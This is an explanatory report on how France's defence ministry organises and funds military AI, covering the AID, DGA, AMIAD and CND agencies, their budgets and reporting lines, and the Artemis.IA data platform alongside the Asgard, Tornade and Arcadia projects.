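# France's Agence de l'innovation de défense and the DGA's defence AI programmes

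## The organisations and who answers to whom

The Agence de l'innovation de défense (AID) is the French defence ministry's agency for funding research and innovation. It is part of the Direction générale de l'armement (DGA), which buys and tests the armed forces' equipment. The AID also coordinated the ministry's work on artificial intelligence until 2024. That task now belongs to a newer agency, the Agence ministérielle pour l'intelligence artificielle de défense (AMIAD), which answers to the minister and not to the DGA. Two other bodies are also involved in defence AI. DGA Maîtrise de l'information (DGA-MI) is the DGA's technical centre at Bruz, near Rennes. The Agence du numérique de défense (AND) ran digital projects from inside the DGA until September 2025, when the ministry merged it into a new Commissariat au numérique de défense (CND).

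AID, AND and AMIAD all began with the legal status of a *service à compétence nationale*. This is a government office with nationwide duties but no legal personality, so it always works under a superior.

| Body | Created | Answers to | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGA | 1961 | The minister | Buying and testing military equipment |
| DGA-MI | 1968, under another name | The DGA's engineering directorate | Technical expertise and tests |
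| AID | 2018 | The head of the DGA | Funding research and innovation |
| AND | Announced December 2020 | The DGA, until the CND took it over in 2025 | Running digital projects |
| AMIAD | 1 May 2024 | The minister, with a move into the CND planned | Producing AI for the forces and advising on it |
| CND | 1 September 2025 | The minister | Running the ministry's networks and digital projects |

### Inside the DGA

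The DGA is headquartered at Balard, the ministry's main site in Paris. Its head, the *délégué général pour l'armement*, is among the minister's most senior subordinates. The directorate committed nearly €38 billion in 2025, more than twice the 2024 figure, which makes it the state's largest investor according to Theatrum Belli, a French site on military affairs. Its formal projects to acquire equipment, known as armament operations, include an aircraft carrier and a third generation of nuclear missile submarines, both launched as operations in 2025. AI work has to fit into an organisation built around projects of that size and duration.

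A decree of 30 August 2018 created AID. *Instruction N° 13167/ARM/DGA/AID* (2021), published in the ministry's Bulletin officiel des armées, sets out the agency's internal rules and gives it four divisions: one for strategy and defence technologies, one for ideas from civilian firms and the ministry's own staff, one for intellectual property and the later use of results, and one for budgets and purchasing. Much of the agency's work is upstream studies (*études amont*), the research and technology projects that the ministry pays for before it decides to buy any equipment.

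AID is tied to the DGA through staffing and contracting as well as its reporting line. Under the 2021 rules, the managers of upstream studies work day to day in the DGA's operations directorate, and the cell that signs AID's innovation contracts belongs to the DGA's arms-purchasing service. A small AI coordination cell, the CCIAD, was separate from the four divisions, and AMIAD took over its mission in 2024.

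That loss did not change AID's own position. In July 2025 the DGA still counted AID's director among its senior managers, and its review of 2025 presents AID's work as part of the DGA's record. Emmanuel Chiva, who signed the 2021 rules as AID's director, later became head of the DGA, and Patrick Pailloux succeeded him in that post on 10 November 2025. Pailloux comes from information security. He became the first head of the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, in 2009, according to a biography on the site of AASSDN, an association of former members of the French special services.

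DGA-MI, which is much older than the AI agencies, opened in 1968 as an electronics centre for the armed forces and took its present name around 2010. At the start of 2021 it had 1,345 staff on a 100-hectare site 15 kilometres from Rennes, and artificial intelligence was already listed among its fields (DGA, 2021). It reports directly to the DGA's engineering and expertise directorate. The Bulletin officiel des armées' *Instruction N° 79/ARM/DGA-MI portant missions et organisation de la direction générale* (2025) divides the centre's technical work among four sub-directorates, two for cyberdefence, one for weapon systems and one for digital systems, none of which has AI in its name. The centre's clients are mainly other parts of the DGA, and the July 2025 list of them includes both AID and AND.

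The AND had the shortest life of the DGA's agencies. Shephard Media's *France creates agency to manage digital projects* describes it as the ministry's internal reference point for managing digital projects. Its programmes included Artemis.IA, the ministry's shared platform for data and AI. At first it answered directly to the head of the DGA, under the Ministère des Armées' *Instruction N° 13259*. By March 2024 it had moved down a level, into the operations directorate, as the full title of the Bulletin officiel des armées' *Instruction N° 573/ARM/DGA/DOMN/AND* (2024) shows.

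### From the national strategy to a separate agency

French defence AI policy starts with the national strategy of 2018, which followed a report by the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani that named defence as one of the main fields of application. According to a Ministère des Armées document, Florence Parly, then the minister, gave a speech on AI and defence at Saclay on 5 April 2019. In September of that year, a ministry task force published its report on how the armed forces should use AI. For the next few years, a small cell at AID coordinated the work, and its head was also the ministry's coordinator for the national strategy.

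Bertrand Rondepierre, who had worked on the defence part of the Villani report, began his career as an engineer at the DGA. He then managed research projects in generative AI at Google before returning to the ministry on 1 February 2024 to set up AMIAD. A year later, he told the defence committee of the lower house of parliament that the ministry had listed about 400 uses of AI by the time he arrived and now needed to get them into service (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu Commission de la défense nationale et des forces armées*, 2025). He said the ministry had contracted out its digital work for decades, but the new strategy called for hiring people who could build AI products themselves.

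That strategy took the form of a ministerial instruction of 18 January 2024, which the minister, Sébastien Lecornu, made public in March. A decree of 23 April created AMIAD with effect from 1 May. The agency's internal rules followed in September.

### AMIAD: the minister's agency on the DGA's site

Under the Bulletin officiel des armées' *Instruction relative à l'organisation et au fonctionnement de l'agence ministérielle* (2024), AMIAD's director reports to the minister through an executive committee that the minister chairs and that sets the ministry's AI strategy. The head of the DGA has no authority over AMIAD but has a say in AI policy as one of the committee's four other permanent members, alongside the chief of the defence staff, the secretary-general for administration and the director-general for digital affairs. AMIAD is separate from the DGA but has several links to it. Its main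 site is inside the grounds of DGA-MI at Bruz, its director is a former DGA engineer, and it inherited its coordinating role from AID, which is part of the DGA.

The director is also the technical authority for defence AI, so his formal opinion on technical questions counts for the whole ministry. His technical sub-director prepares those opinions. The agency also has some powers to assess and certify AI products.

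AMIAD does not report to the DGA, but it relies heavily on it for its daily running. The DGA is its employing administration and runs some of its purchasing procedures. DGA-MI handles much of its recruitment and personnel management, and is its main contact for security and everyday services on the site. A new agency could hardly have started so fast without relying on an existing administration, but the arrangement gives the DGA practical influence that does not appear in the formal reporting lines.

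In January 2025 the deputy Aurélien Saintoul asked who gave AMIAD its orders. Rondepierre replied that he worked under the minister and was free to choose what he thought useful in AI, but that in practice he consulted the armed forces, the DGA and the administration before deciding anything. He compared this to a balancing act and said it was working well so far. He also acknowledged that many AI programmes remained with the DGA and that he sometimes met reluctance there.

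AMIAD has three sites. The management, secretariat and technical teams are at Bruz. The research division, which leans towards fundamental research and publication, is at the École polytechnique in Palaiseau, south of Paris. A small office at Balard keeps the agency close to the ministry's headquarters. Since September 2025, the computing infrastructure that AMIAD oversees has also included a classified supercomputer at Suresnes, just west of Paris.

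The agency grew quickly at first. It started with about fifty experts from existing ministry teams, who joined from September 2024, and hired fifty to sixty more within months. Rondepierre put the staff at 105 on 1 January 2025 and expected 115 soon after, against a target of 300 in 2026. Three in four hires were to be technical. About thirty of the 300 were to be serving military personnel, posted for two or three years to take some knowledge of AI back to their units. A ministry profile reproduced in AASSDN's *Innovation* (2026) in March 2026 repeats the figure of 300 recruits by the end of the year but gives no current headcount. The last firm number is therefore the 105 from January 2025, which is nearly two years old.

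### The position in late 2026

Catherine Vautrin, the current minister, opened AMIAD's own building at Bruz on 19 June 2026. At the opening, she declared defence AI an essential security interest of the nation, a status that allows exceptional purchasing procedures under European law. AMIAD is responsible for carrying out the decision, according to the ministry's statement, reproduced in AASSDN's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Theatrum Belli's *Ministère des Armées* (2026) reports that AMIAD had agreed in February to set up a joint laboratory for robotics and AI with the engineering school ENSTA.

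Rondepierre was still in charge in October 2026, when he and France's military representative to NATO were seeking allied support for an AI centre in Rennes. La Lettre's *Paris wins London and Berlin's backing for NATO AI centre in Brittany* (2026) lists Britain, Germany and Italy among the supporters. NATO has frozen the creation of such centres, so France is going ahead on its own and hopes for accreditation later. Le Monde Informatique's *Rennes va accueillir un centre international dédié à l'IA de défense* (2026) gives an opening date of summer 2027 and a minimum staff of 34, half of them French. The centre will work on common methods for evaluating and deploying military AI, while AMIAD will build systems for the French forces. Six allies have shown interest, but none had formally committed by mid-November.

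The DGA is also pursuing AI itself, alongside the new agency. Its armament digital systems service (S2NA) is setting up a data and AI service centre, the CSD/IA, according to *DGA* (2026), the CGT trade union's account of the first meeting of a DGA working group on AI on 20 January 2026. The meeting dealt with office uses such as recruitment and purchasing, and the DGA's head of personnel said that AI inside weapons programmes was outside the group's remit. That limit applied to the talks with the unions, and whether it also applies to the centre is unclear. AMIAD's rules of September 2024 already mention a "CSD-IA" as another producer of defence AI with which AMIAD should conclude agreements, so the DGA had either planned the centre for well over a year before the meeting or was reorganising something that already existed.

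A larger change came from outside the DGA when Lecornu announced the CND, a single organisation for the ministry's digital work, on 3 December 2024. It began on 1 September 2025, sixteen months after AI coordination had left AID. Its first head was General Erwan Rolland, with an armaments engineer, Lionel Morin, as his deputy. The Ministère des Armées' *Réforme du numérique au ministère* (2025) places the CND directly under the minister and gives it the tasks and resources of the DGA's digital agency (AND), the digital policy directorate (DGNUM) and the joint directorate that ran the armed forces' networks (DIRISI).

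The CGT union (2025) called the merger timetable excessively tight, while noting the minister's promise that no posts would be cut. The CND was the named buyer in a June 2026 tender for the ministry's unclassified cloud hosting (BOAMP, *Réalisation en mode agile des produits constituant l'infrastructure d'hébergement cloud non classifiée*, 2026). La Lettre's *Les entreprises du Cercle de l'arbalète se positionnent sur les marchés* (2026) puts the CND's purchases at €1.3 billion a year.

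It has been unclear from the start whether AMIAD will follow AND into the CND. At the January 2025 hearing, the deputy Anne Le Hénanff, who had recommended clearer lines of responsibility in an earlier budget report, said the planned commissariat seemed to complicate them further and asked how much autonomy AMIAD would keep. Rondepierre answered that his agency would join once it had finished growing, and that the ministry could start thinking about it from the end of 2026. He welcomed the move because a single digital operator could supply the hosting and software that his teams then had to arrange themselves, and he expected to keep reporting to the minister. By August 2025 the ministry had announced that AMIAD would join in 2026.

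There is little sign that AMIAD has merged into the CND. The ministry profile reposted in March 2026 still places it directly under the minister, and press reports in the autumn treat it as a separate agency, although it could keep its name and director inside the CND. Even a completed merger would not return AMIAD to the DGA, because the CND also answers to the minister. At most, Rondepierre would report to the minister through General Rolland.

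## Who pays for defence AI and who coordinates it

The 2024 reorganisation moved AI coordination from the DGA to AMIAD but left much of the money with the DGA. The French ministry separates research funding, equipment purchasing and policy coordination, although one AI project may need all three. AID pays laboratories and companies to find out whether an idea works. When the armed forces want the result in service, the DGA usually buys it through an armament operation, which has a formal specification and a far larger budget. AMIAD is responsible for setting priorities and preventing two services from building the same tool, but many of the budgets concerned are outside its control.

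### How AID funds projects

AID gets its money mainly from the budget line for upstream studies, which had about €1 billion in payments in the draft budget for 2025. Anne Le Hénanff's opinion on that budget for the defence committee, *Environnement et prospective de la politique de défense* (2024), lists four kinds of work that this line funds: defence technology projects, acceleration projects, research projects, and small projects that ministry staff propose.

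Defence technology projects take most of the money. There is no open competition for them in the usual sense. The ministry decides which technologies its future weapons will need, and AID's managers run the studies with large contractors such as Thales. Successful work is meant to end up in a weapons programme, but getting there can take decades. The navy received its first quantum gravimeter, an instrument that measures gravity, in 2024. The research behind it began with a doctoral thesis in 2002, according to the Ministère des Armées' *Bilan d'activités 2024*, AID's annual report.

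Laboratories and smaller companies apply for the other instruments, some of which the national research agency (ANR) runs for AID. ANR's presentation of the 2026 calls, *Appels à projets financés par le Ministère des Armées*, gives the terms.

| Instrument | Who applies | Who judges | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral grants | Doctoral projects of interest to defence | AID | €65,000 to €130,000 per thesis, about 120 a year |
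| ASTRID | Teams with at least one French research laboratory | Scientific peers and ministry representatives | Up to €400,000 per project, about €12 million a year |
| ASTRID Maturation | A laboratory and a company, following an earlier defence-funded project | Ministry representatives | Up to €800,000 per project, €5 million a year |
| RAPID | Companies with fewer than 2,000 employees, alone or with partners | AID, all year round | About €750,000 per project on average, €35 million a year |
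| Acceleration contracts | Companies | A committee that meets every two weeks | €10 million to €15 million a year |

ASTRID pays for early research with both civil and military uses. Peer reviewers assess scientific quality and feasibility, while the ministry's representatives assess how much defence needs the result and how risky the project is. Successful teams can apply to ASTRID Maturation, which is closed to newcomers and is meant to move the work from the laboratory to a company. RAPID covers between 25% and 80% of a project's cost. Its budget varies considerably from year to year. The 2025 draft budget gave it €29 million, down from €44 million in 2024.

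Acceleration projects start from a product or idea already on the civilian market. The company submits it to AID's single entry desk, which collects opinions from inside and outside the agency. Under the 2021 rules in the Bulletin officiel des armées, the head of AID's open innovation division chairs the committee that selects projects. A successful project may then be "scaled up", meaning it moves closer to deployment, either directly in the forces or through a DGA armament operation.

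AID also issues themed calls. Some are calls for projects, which award grants to the winners. Others are calls for expressions of interest, which it uses to find out who could do what. ANR warns that the expressions-of-interest calls it runs for the ministry bring no funding, although they can lead to a call that does.

All the instruments in the table, together with AID's research partnerships and its funding for engineering schools, come to roughly €95 million a year, less than a tenth of AID's budget. Start-ups, which know AID through RAPID and the entry desk, therefore see only a small part of what the agency does.

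### The 2025 results and the missing AI figure

AID committed €1.173 billion in 2025, up from €986 million in 2024. Theatrum Belli's *Ouverture*, a summary of the agency's report for 2025, counts 187 new research projects (147 in 2024), 158 acceleration projects (120 in 2024) and 18 projects scaled up (15 in 2024).

These numbers cover all defence innovation, including laser weapons, a spaceplane and body armour for women. The agency divides its spending by military domain. Nuclear deterrence received €305 million, aeronautics and missiles €244 million, and information and intelligence €112.5 million. AI has no separate line because AI projects are counted within these domains. For example, REC-AUTO, which uses AI to recognise a target that a sensor has already detected, appears under protection and surveillance.

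Under the 2019–2025 spending plan, the ministry aimed to spend about €100 million a year on AI, with a little under a third of that on upstream studies. The same amount today would be less than 3% of AID's commitments. The share has probably risen since the ministry made AI a priority in 2024, but AID's published totals don't show whether it has.

### Money for trustworthy AI

Trustworthy AI means systems that are reliable, explainable or certifiable. The clearest example of AID funding for it is a special ASTRID call on AI in 2021. ANR records five winning projects and total funding of €1,476,884, an average of just under €300,000 each.

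Only part of that sum, possibly a small part, went to trustworthy AI. *L'Intelligence Artificielle dans les systèmes de défense* (Krajecki and Serfaty, 2021), a presentation by two AID officials while the call was open, set out three themes. One was general methods for defence AI, which included reliability, robustness, verification and explainability, but also AI that learns from little data or runs on embedded hardware. The others were the processing of large and varied data, and speech and language. ANR's presentation doesn't name the projects or break the sum down by theme, so €1.48 million is only an upper limit on the funding for trustworthy AI.

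AID also funds AI research through partnerships, on which it spends about €15 million a year across all subjects. Krajecki and Serfaty list an AI agreement with the computer science institute Inria from December 2019 and four AI research chairs that the ministry financed through ANR. Inria set up a defence unit in March 2020. It has since led more than 70 projects, nearly all on AI, according to *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a report by the Cour des comptes, the national audit court. The court gives no total cost for the projects and does not say how many concern reliability.

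Confiance.ai, a civil programme, has a more visible record, with more than a hundred software components for trustworthy AI online and a white paper on critical systems published in 2022. The programme's subject is close to the DGA's concerns, but a national innovation fund paid for it, so it should not count as AID spending. On the published figures, AID's identifiable spending on trustworthy AI is very small compared with what the ministry plans to spend on AI as a whole.

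### From a call to a purchase: AI for brigade command posts

A French army brigade plans its manoeuvres using a set method called MEDOT, in which command post staff analyse the situation and work out a plan. The Agence de l'innovation de défense (AID) issued a call for expressions of interest in AI applications that could help these staff. The application form, *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt pour l'utilisation de l'IA*, shows what a company had to do to take part.

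Companies, laboratories and groups could apply. They had to demonstrate, or at least argue on theoretical grounds, that they could build an "intelligent" function for one or more of the analyses in tactical planning. Both rule-based systems and machine learning qualified. Applicants also had to explain which data they would use, how they would protect the data, what computing power they needed, and how they would measure success.

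Applicants also had to say whether they wanted to use the development kit for the Artemis.IA platform and how they might eventually move their product onto the platform. AID counted the answer in its assessment. The requirement made sense as a way to avoid giving the army another isolated application, but it also tied a small exploratory project to the progress of a large DGA programme.

Projects were to last six months, renewable once. The form contains no funding amount and no commitment to buy. Each later step would require a new decision, often by different people. A company with a promising result would still need money to turn it into a product, perhaps from an acceleration contract or a RAPID grant. The army could then adopt the tool directly, or the DGA could include it in an armament operation, which has its own requirements and tests.

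Experience with a scheme separate from AID's calls suggests that many projects stop before adoption. The Cour des comptes describes a dozen "AI challenges" under the national strategy, in which companies and public bodies set problems for AI developers in four sectors, including defence and security. The sponsors adopted the technology in only about one case in ten. The economy ministry's evaluation attributed this to a lack of rigorous checks on whether the solutions were robust enough for their intended use. A brigade staff would need the same checks on a planning tool before relying on it.

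### What AMIAD took over and what AID kept

Under the 2021 rules, the CCIAD, AID's former AI cell, was responsible for turning the ministry's strategy into an AI roadmap, following a steering committee's priorities, and for making sure that the armed forces and directorates carried it out. Krajecki and Serfaty describe a small core team with a network across the services, which shared results, pooled databases and computing resources, and spread knowledge of AI. The rules gave the cell no budget or power to sign contracts.

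When AMIAD took over that mission, AID kept its funding instruments. It also remained in charge of innovation projects involving AI, with technical advice from AMIAD, and kept the main relationship with industry on them. Le Hénanff lists research, technical expertise, knowledge of the AI industry, innovation policy and international work as areas where the two agencies would cooperate.

The division is less clear in practice. A start-up with an AI product for the forces would normally go to AID's entry desk, but AMIAD also works with companies directly. Its best-known partner is the French developer Mistral AI. Rondepierre told deputies in January 2025 that he had no reason to use his own teams when a company could deliver at the right level, price and time. That is a sensible way to decide whether to build or buy, but it leaves unclear which agency a company should approach first.

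The agencies were drafting a working charter to deal with such questions. It would set out their responsibilities, the points of contact between them and AMIAD's role in AID's procedures. In October 2024, Le Hénanff reported that they expected to sign it by the end of the year. It is unclear whether they did.

### Where the €2 billion sits

The ministry planned to spend nearly €2 billion on AI and data between 2024 and 2030, according to Le Hénanff. In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 35* (2025), the record of Rondepierre's hearing, he puts the figure at €1.8 billion and the committee's chairman puts it at more than €2 billion. Le Hénanff's figure averages about €285 million a year, nearly three times the old target of €100 million, although the new total includes data as well as AI.

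The seven-year military spending law did not originally earmark this money. Its annex mentioned AI only in passing, and the ministry made AI a priority in a later annual update. The plan covers the creation of AMIAD, buildings at Bruz and Suresnes, computing power, and work on data and cloud services. It also covers AI applications for weapons, operations and administration.

Funding for defence AI is divided among different bodies and budget programmes. The Asgard supercomputer at Suresnes comes under the programme for preparing and deploying the forces, while upstream studies come under a different one. AMIAD's running costs were only about €2 million in 2025. The agency also had project money from the AI plan, but its director, Rondepierre, did not tell deputies how much. He said the ministry had chosen not to transfer all the funds to AMIAD, so many programmes stayed with the DGA and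 its usual managers.

The 2025 draft budget included €700 million in commitments for the combat drone programme, and the deputy Frank Giletti asked how much of that would pay for the AI the drone needs to act autonomously. Rondepierre gave no figure, explaining that the programme belonged to the DGA and that he did not run it.

Le Hénanff had run into the same difficulty three months earlier. She supported the 2025 budget but found the AI effort hard to assess because it was spread over several objectives within upstream studies. The Cour des comptes later made a similar criticism of the first phase of the civil-led national AI strategy, on which the state spent about €1.3 billion with patchy monitoring. The problem therefore extends beyond the defence ministry, and secrecy only partly explains it.

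Her other main criticism concerned governance. AMIAD would have to work with AID, DGA-MI and the ministry's three digital bodies of the time, and companies had told her this worried them. Several services had already started similar projects, some of which overlapped with Artemis.IA. She wanted AMIAD to have strong powers so that it would not become one more office to consult.

There is a reasonable case for leaving responsibility spread out. The armed forces own the data and know what they need from it. Rondepierre said he had tried not to take over their projects, and that AMIAD should handle the hardest technical work and shared problems such as infrastructure and security accreditation. AI inside an aircraft or submarine also has to fit the rest of the machine, which is a reason to leave it with the DGA manager responsible for the whole programme. Le Hénanff herself accepted much of this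 and did not want AMIAD to dictate every service's choices.

The DGA could keep its programmes and still report how much of each one's budget goes to AI. Without these figures, Parliament cannot see the AI spending that AMIAD has to coordinate, and AMIAD itself may not see all of it.

### Two changes to purchasing in 2026

La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026) reported on 2 November that the DGA had begun a broad review of its contract clauses. It wants to require open architectures, which let other suppliers add software, so that equipment can use AI from start-ups and from AMIAD.

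Rondepierre had said at his hearing that putting a small company's algorithm into a submarine or an aircraft requires cooperation between that company, the main contractor and the state, and that the system has to be designed to allow it. If the contract doesn't cover this, the main contractor may be the only one able to make the change. New clauses would give AMIAD a way to get AI into equipment that the DGA buys, without transferring any of the DGA's budget. They would help most with future contracts, since equipment already in service may need costly changes.

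The other change came in June 2026, when Vautrin designated defence AI an essential security interest. This gives the ministry stronger grounds, under Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, for negotiating directly with a chosen company instead of holding the usual open competition, or for keeping a contract in France. The ministry would still have to justify an exception if a competitor challenged it.

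The designation adds no money. Le Hénanff had warned in 2024 that the DGA placed too few AI orders to sustain specialised French companies, and that some were leaving for the United States. Faster procedures could help a company that already has a buyer in the ministry, but they will not make up for a lack of orders.

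## Artemis.IA, the shared data and AI platform

Artemis.IA is a secure platform on which the French defence ministry can store large volumes of data, process them and run AI applications. The name is short for *Architecture de traitement et d'exploitation massive de l'information multi-sources et d'intelligence artificielle*, roughly "architecture for large-scale processing and use of multi-source information and AI". In June 2022 the DGA ordered the first operational version from Athea, a joint venture of the French companies Atos and Thales. The DGA wanted a common platform for the whole ministry, starting with military intelligence and later extending to maintenance, health and other fields.

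### How the platform works

Sensors on military equipment now produce far more data than any staff can read. According to the Direction générale de l'armement's *Le ministère des Armées lance la réalisation du projet ARTEMIS.IA* (2022), Artemis.IA is meant to analyse and cross-reference data of every kind and quickly get the useful part to the forces. The statement lists the platform's functions but not its technical design, so the steps below are based on how data platforms of this type usually work.

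Maritime surveillance is among the uses the DGA had identified by 2022. In a hypothetical case, an intelligence analyst might want to know which cargo ships switched off their tracking signal near a certain port last month and met another vessel while the signal was off.

The platform first takes in satellite images, radar tracks, the position signals that ships broadcast, port records and written reports, which come from different systems in different formats. It converts them into forms it can handle together, and records where each item came from and when.

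Each stored item keeps its classification. A press article may be open to everyone, a satellite image may be secret, and only a few people may be allowed to access an intercepted call. If these limits stay attached to the data, people with different clearances can use the same search tool.

Software then indexes the names, places, dates and objects in the material so that the analyst doesn't have to open the files one by one. AI is particularly useful here because an image model can pick out the ships in a photograph and a language model can find a ship's name in a foreign-language report.

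The next step is to link items that appear to concern the same ship. One database may list it under a registration number and another under an old name, while an image shows only a hull of a certain length. These links let the analyst answer the question, but they can also introduce serious errors. If the software merges two ships with similar names, it attaches everything known about one to the other.

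The analyst can now run the query from an application on the platform. The platform checks the analyst's access rights, finds the gaps in the tracking signals, compares them with radar tracks and images from the same hours, and returns perhaps four candidate ships with the evidence for each. The analyst opens the images and decides which matches are convincing. A colleague with a lower clearance might get two ships from the same query, or none.

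The applications are separate from the platform, and Athea does not have to write them all. The DGA planned a development kit that other companies and laboratories could use to build their own. AID asked about this kit in its call for brigade planning tools. A small company that uses it can concentrate on the analysis, since the platform already provides storage and access control.

### From an idea in 2015 to the 2022 contract

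Rondepierre conceived the project in 2015, long before he became AMIAD's director. Ten years later, he told deputies that bulk data storage and processing had been becoming a critical problem in 2015, and that the ministry had needed computing infrastructure to deal with it. The project therefore predates AID, as well as AND, which later ran it.

Artemis.IA went through three phases, according to the French AI news site ActuIA. The first was a proof of concept. In the second, companies built competing demonstrators, which the ministry installed in its own services for operational users to try. In a 2022 statement, the DGA said these trials had confirmed the platform's benefits and technical choices, but it gave no measurements.

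The third phase, industrialisation, went to Athea. Atos and Thales launched the joint venture in May 2021, according to Thales' *ATHEA selected by the French Ministry of the Armed Forces*, although ActuIA gives July. Its partners included Capgemini, Sopra Steria and Airbus Defence and Space, along with smaller companies and research organisations. This brought much of French industry into the project, but left fewer large French firms outside it that could have offered the ministry an alternative.

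The DGA placed the first order on 24 June 2022 and announced it on 8 July. By then Athea had been working on this phase for over a year, with about a hundred experts. The contract covered the first operational platform, a series of improved versions, training, and support for three years. The first application was to help the joint intelligence services combine information from many sources, with delivery from 2023. Applications for other parts of the ministry would follow.

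The cost of Artemis.IA is not public. The DGA's statement gives a figure of more than €700 million, which was the total planned for all defence AI from 2019 to 2025.

The DGA placed the order for the platform, and its digital agency, AND, led the project. The CND has presumably inherited the platform along with AND's other work. Nothing indicates that AID paid for or managed it, and AID's only known connection is that it encourages companies to build applications for it. DGA-MI may well have advised on the platform or tested parts of it, since AND was one of its clients, but the DGA's 2022 statement does not mention the centre.

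### The dispute over results

On 29 January 2025, the deputy Édouard Bénard told Rondepierre that the programme given to Thales and Atos in 2022 had not yet produced concrete results. He asked what had caused the delay, and whether it pointed to a structural difficulty in advancing AI projects in France.

According to the Assemblée nationale record, Rondepierre began his reply with "Je plaide coupable" (I plead guilty). He said he had designed the project when the technology was probably not mature enough, and that the ministry had been right a little too early. He accepted that people could question the money spent and the speed of the work, but said that some things had been delivered, such as the ministry's new chatbot.

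Rondepierre's explanation fits the years before 2022 better than the years after. When the DGA signed the industrialisation contract, it stated that users had tested the technology and that the chosen solutions worked. If the technology was still immature then, the DGA's assessment was too optimistic; otherwise, the delay after 2022 needs another explanation, which Rondepierre did not give.

The chatbot is part of GenIAl.intradef, a generative AI service on the ministry's internal network that answers questions, helps with drafting, summarises documents and translates. A data and AI centre under the secretary-general for administration started developing it in 2022, and staff began to get access in December 2024, after a trial of several months. AMIAD adapted the language model to the ministry's vocabulary. *GenIAl.intradef* (Ministère des Armées, 2025) lists Artemis.IA among the investments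 the service draws on, along with an internal cloud called C1DR, computing capacity on the network and AMIAD itself. In a separate press statement, the ministry calls Artemis.IA a secure base for deploying AI services.

Bénard's claim that there were no concrete results was too strong, because a service that relies on the platform had begun to open the month before. But GenIAl.intradef is weak evidence that Artemis.IA does what the DGA bought it for. Another part of the ministry built the service, and Artemis.IA is only one of several components it relies on. Summarising a memo is also much less demanding than linking satellite images to intercepted calls across several levels of secrecy.

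Rondepierre's answer to another deputy, Jean-Louis Thiériot, at the same hearing suggests that this harder problem remained unsolved. Asked how the ministry brought its data together, Rondepierre replied that its rules for secret information still reflected paper documents locked in safes. Intelligence, tactical and logistics data sat in separate silos with different classifications, and combining them clashed with principles of both security and system design. His main challenge for 2025 was to find technical ways to do it, and after that the ministry would have to deal with working habits, risk-taking and perhaps regulation. He was describing the ministry as a whole and did not mention Artemis.IA in this answer, but the platform's purpose was to combine data from many sources, and as head of AMIAD he was still looking for ways to do that two and a half years after the order.

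Some of the obstacles were outside Athea's control, since a contractor cannot change classification rules or make a service share its files. Le Hénanff's finding that several services had started projects overlapping with Artemis.IA also suggests this. They may have found the shared platform too slow or unsuited to their work, or preferred to keep their data.

Few of the later figures that would help settle the question are public. The ministry planned to extend GenIAl.intradef to all its staff, with the main increase in the first quarter of 2025, but its account of the service doesn't include the number of users. Neither a delivery date nor the number of analysts is public for the intelligence application promised from 2023, which is unsurprising for a classified system. The three years of support in the 2022 contract would have ended around 2025 or 2026, depending on when they began, and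 it is unclear what has replaced them.

Complaints about slow deployment extend beyond this programme. In 2026 GICAT, the trade association for the French land defence industry, published a report calling for faster operational use of AI. Theatrum Belli's *Intelligence artificielle militaire* summarises the report. The industry has an interest in more orders, and Thales, which co-founded Athea, was in the working group that wrote the report.

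### Asgard and Tornade

People confuse Artemis.IA with three other projects, partly because some of the same companies keep turning up.

| Project | Purpose | Main companies | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artemis.IA | Storing and linking data, running AI applications | Athea (Atos and Thales) | Supports the ministry's generative AI service; intelligence use not public |
| Asgard | Training large AI models | Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Orange | Installed at Suresnes in 2025 |
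| Tornade | Analysing images | Preligens, now Safran.AI | Contract awarded by the DGA |
| Arcadia | Command and control | Mistral AI, Safran.AI, Thales, Airbus | In trials |

The Asgard supercomputer is for training large models, which means repeatedly adjusting billions of numerical values using many processors at once. A data platform mostly stores and searches data and runs models that are already trained. The ministry could train a model on Asgard and then use it in an application on Artemis.IA.

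The ministry announced the purchase in October 2024. Before the machine arrived, Rondepierre told deputies that retraining a large language model for defence would take up the entire computer he then had. He also warned that the new machine would be obsolete within a few years, so the ministry would have to keep investing. French control has limits here too. Hewlett Packard Enterprise is American, and Rondepierre said the ministry had no choice but to buy its graphics processors from Nvidia, another American company, through its partners.

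Tornade, an image analysis contract, has a narrower purpose. ActuIA reports that the DGA awarded it to Preligens, a French company specialising in AI for satellite images, which Safran bought in 2024 and renamed Safran.AI. In the shipping example, a tool of this type would find the hull in the photograph and give its position and length. Artemis.IA would then link that result to the radar tracks and port records. The ministry has good reason to connect the two, but there is no public information on whether it has done so.

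### Arcadia, the command system that builds on Artemis

Arcadia is an AI-assisted command system that combines battlefield data into a single picture to help commanders decide what to do. France is developing it as an alternative to the Maven Smart System, which NATO bought from the American company Palantir in 2025.

Arcadia draws on earlier work from the Artemis project, according to *Francia pondrá a prueba su propio sistema de mando*, a repost by the Argentine defence university UNDEF of a June 2026 article from the American site C4ISRNET. It is unclear how much of the Artemis software carries over. The article dates Artemis from 2022, the year of the industrialisation contract. Arcadia is best understood as a separate programme that reuses some of the older one. The first application planned for Artemis.IA was for intelligence analysts, whereas Arcadia is for command posts, including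 those in the field.

That difference affects the design. General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the army staff, told reporters that Arcadia would be highly decentralised. Command posts would connect to servers deployed in the field, which would form a mesh with no distant central cloud. A post that lost its connection could keep working with the data it held.

Justel also wanted an open system that any company could connect to. Without naming a programme, he criticised the old habit of handing a system to one manufacturer, which then controls all access and owns the data. Artemis.IA has a single main contractor, although its development kit was supposed to open the system to other companies.

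The army tried Arcadia in exercises in Romania and France before taking it to a NATO exercise in Poland, scheduled for 8 to 26 June 2026 (Euronews, 2026). The ministry showed Arcadia to the press on 29 September. It will enter service at the end of 2027 at the earliest, according to *« Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines »* (Lausson, 2026).

Maven is well ahead of Artemis.IA. An American officer at NATO's military headquarters said in June that Maven already worked with more than ten of the alliance's systems. Justel argued that it did not meet NATO's standards for linking national networks, but Palantir replied that it complied with the principles and was working towards certification. The stronger French argument is about control, because general staff officers do not want to depend on a foreign supplier for the software they use to view a battle. In October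 the chief of the defence staff said that France could rely on neither China nor the United States to master its data (Boursorama's *IA de défense* (2026)).

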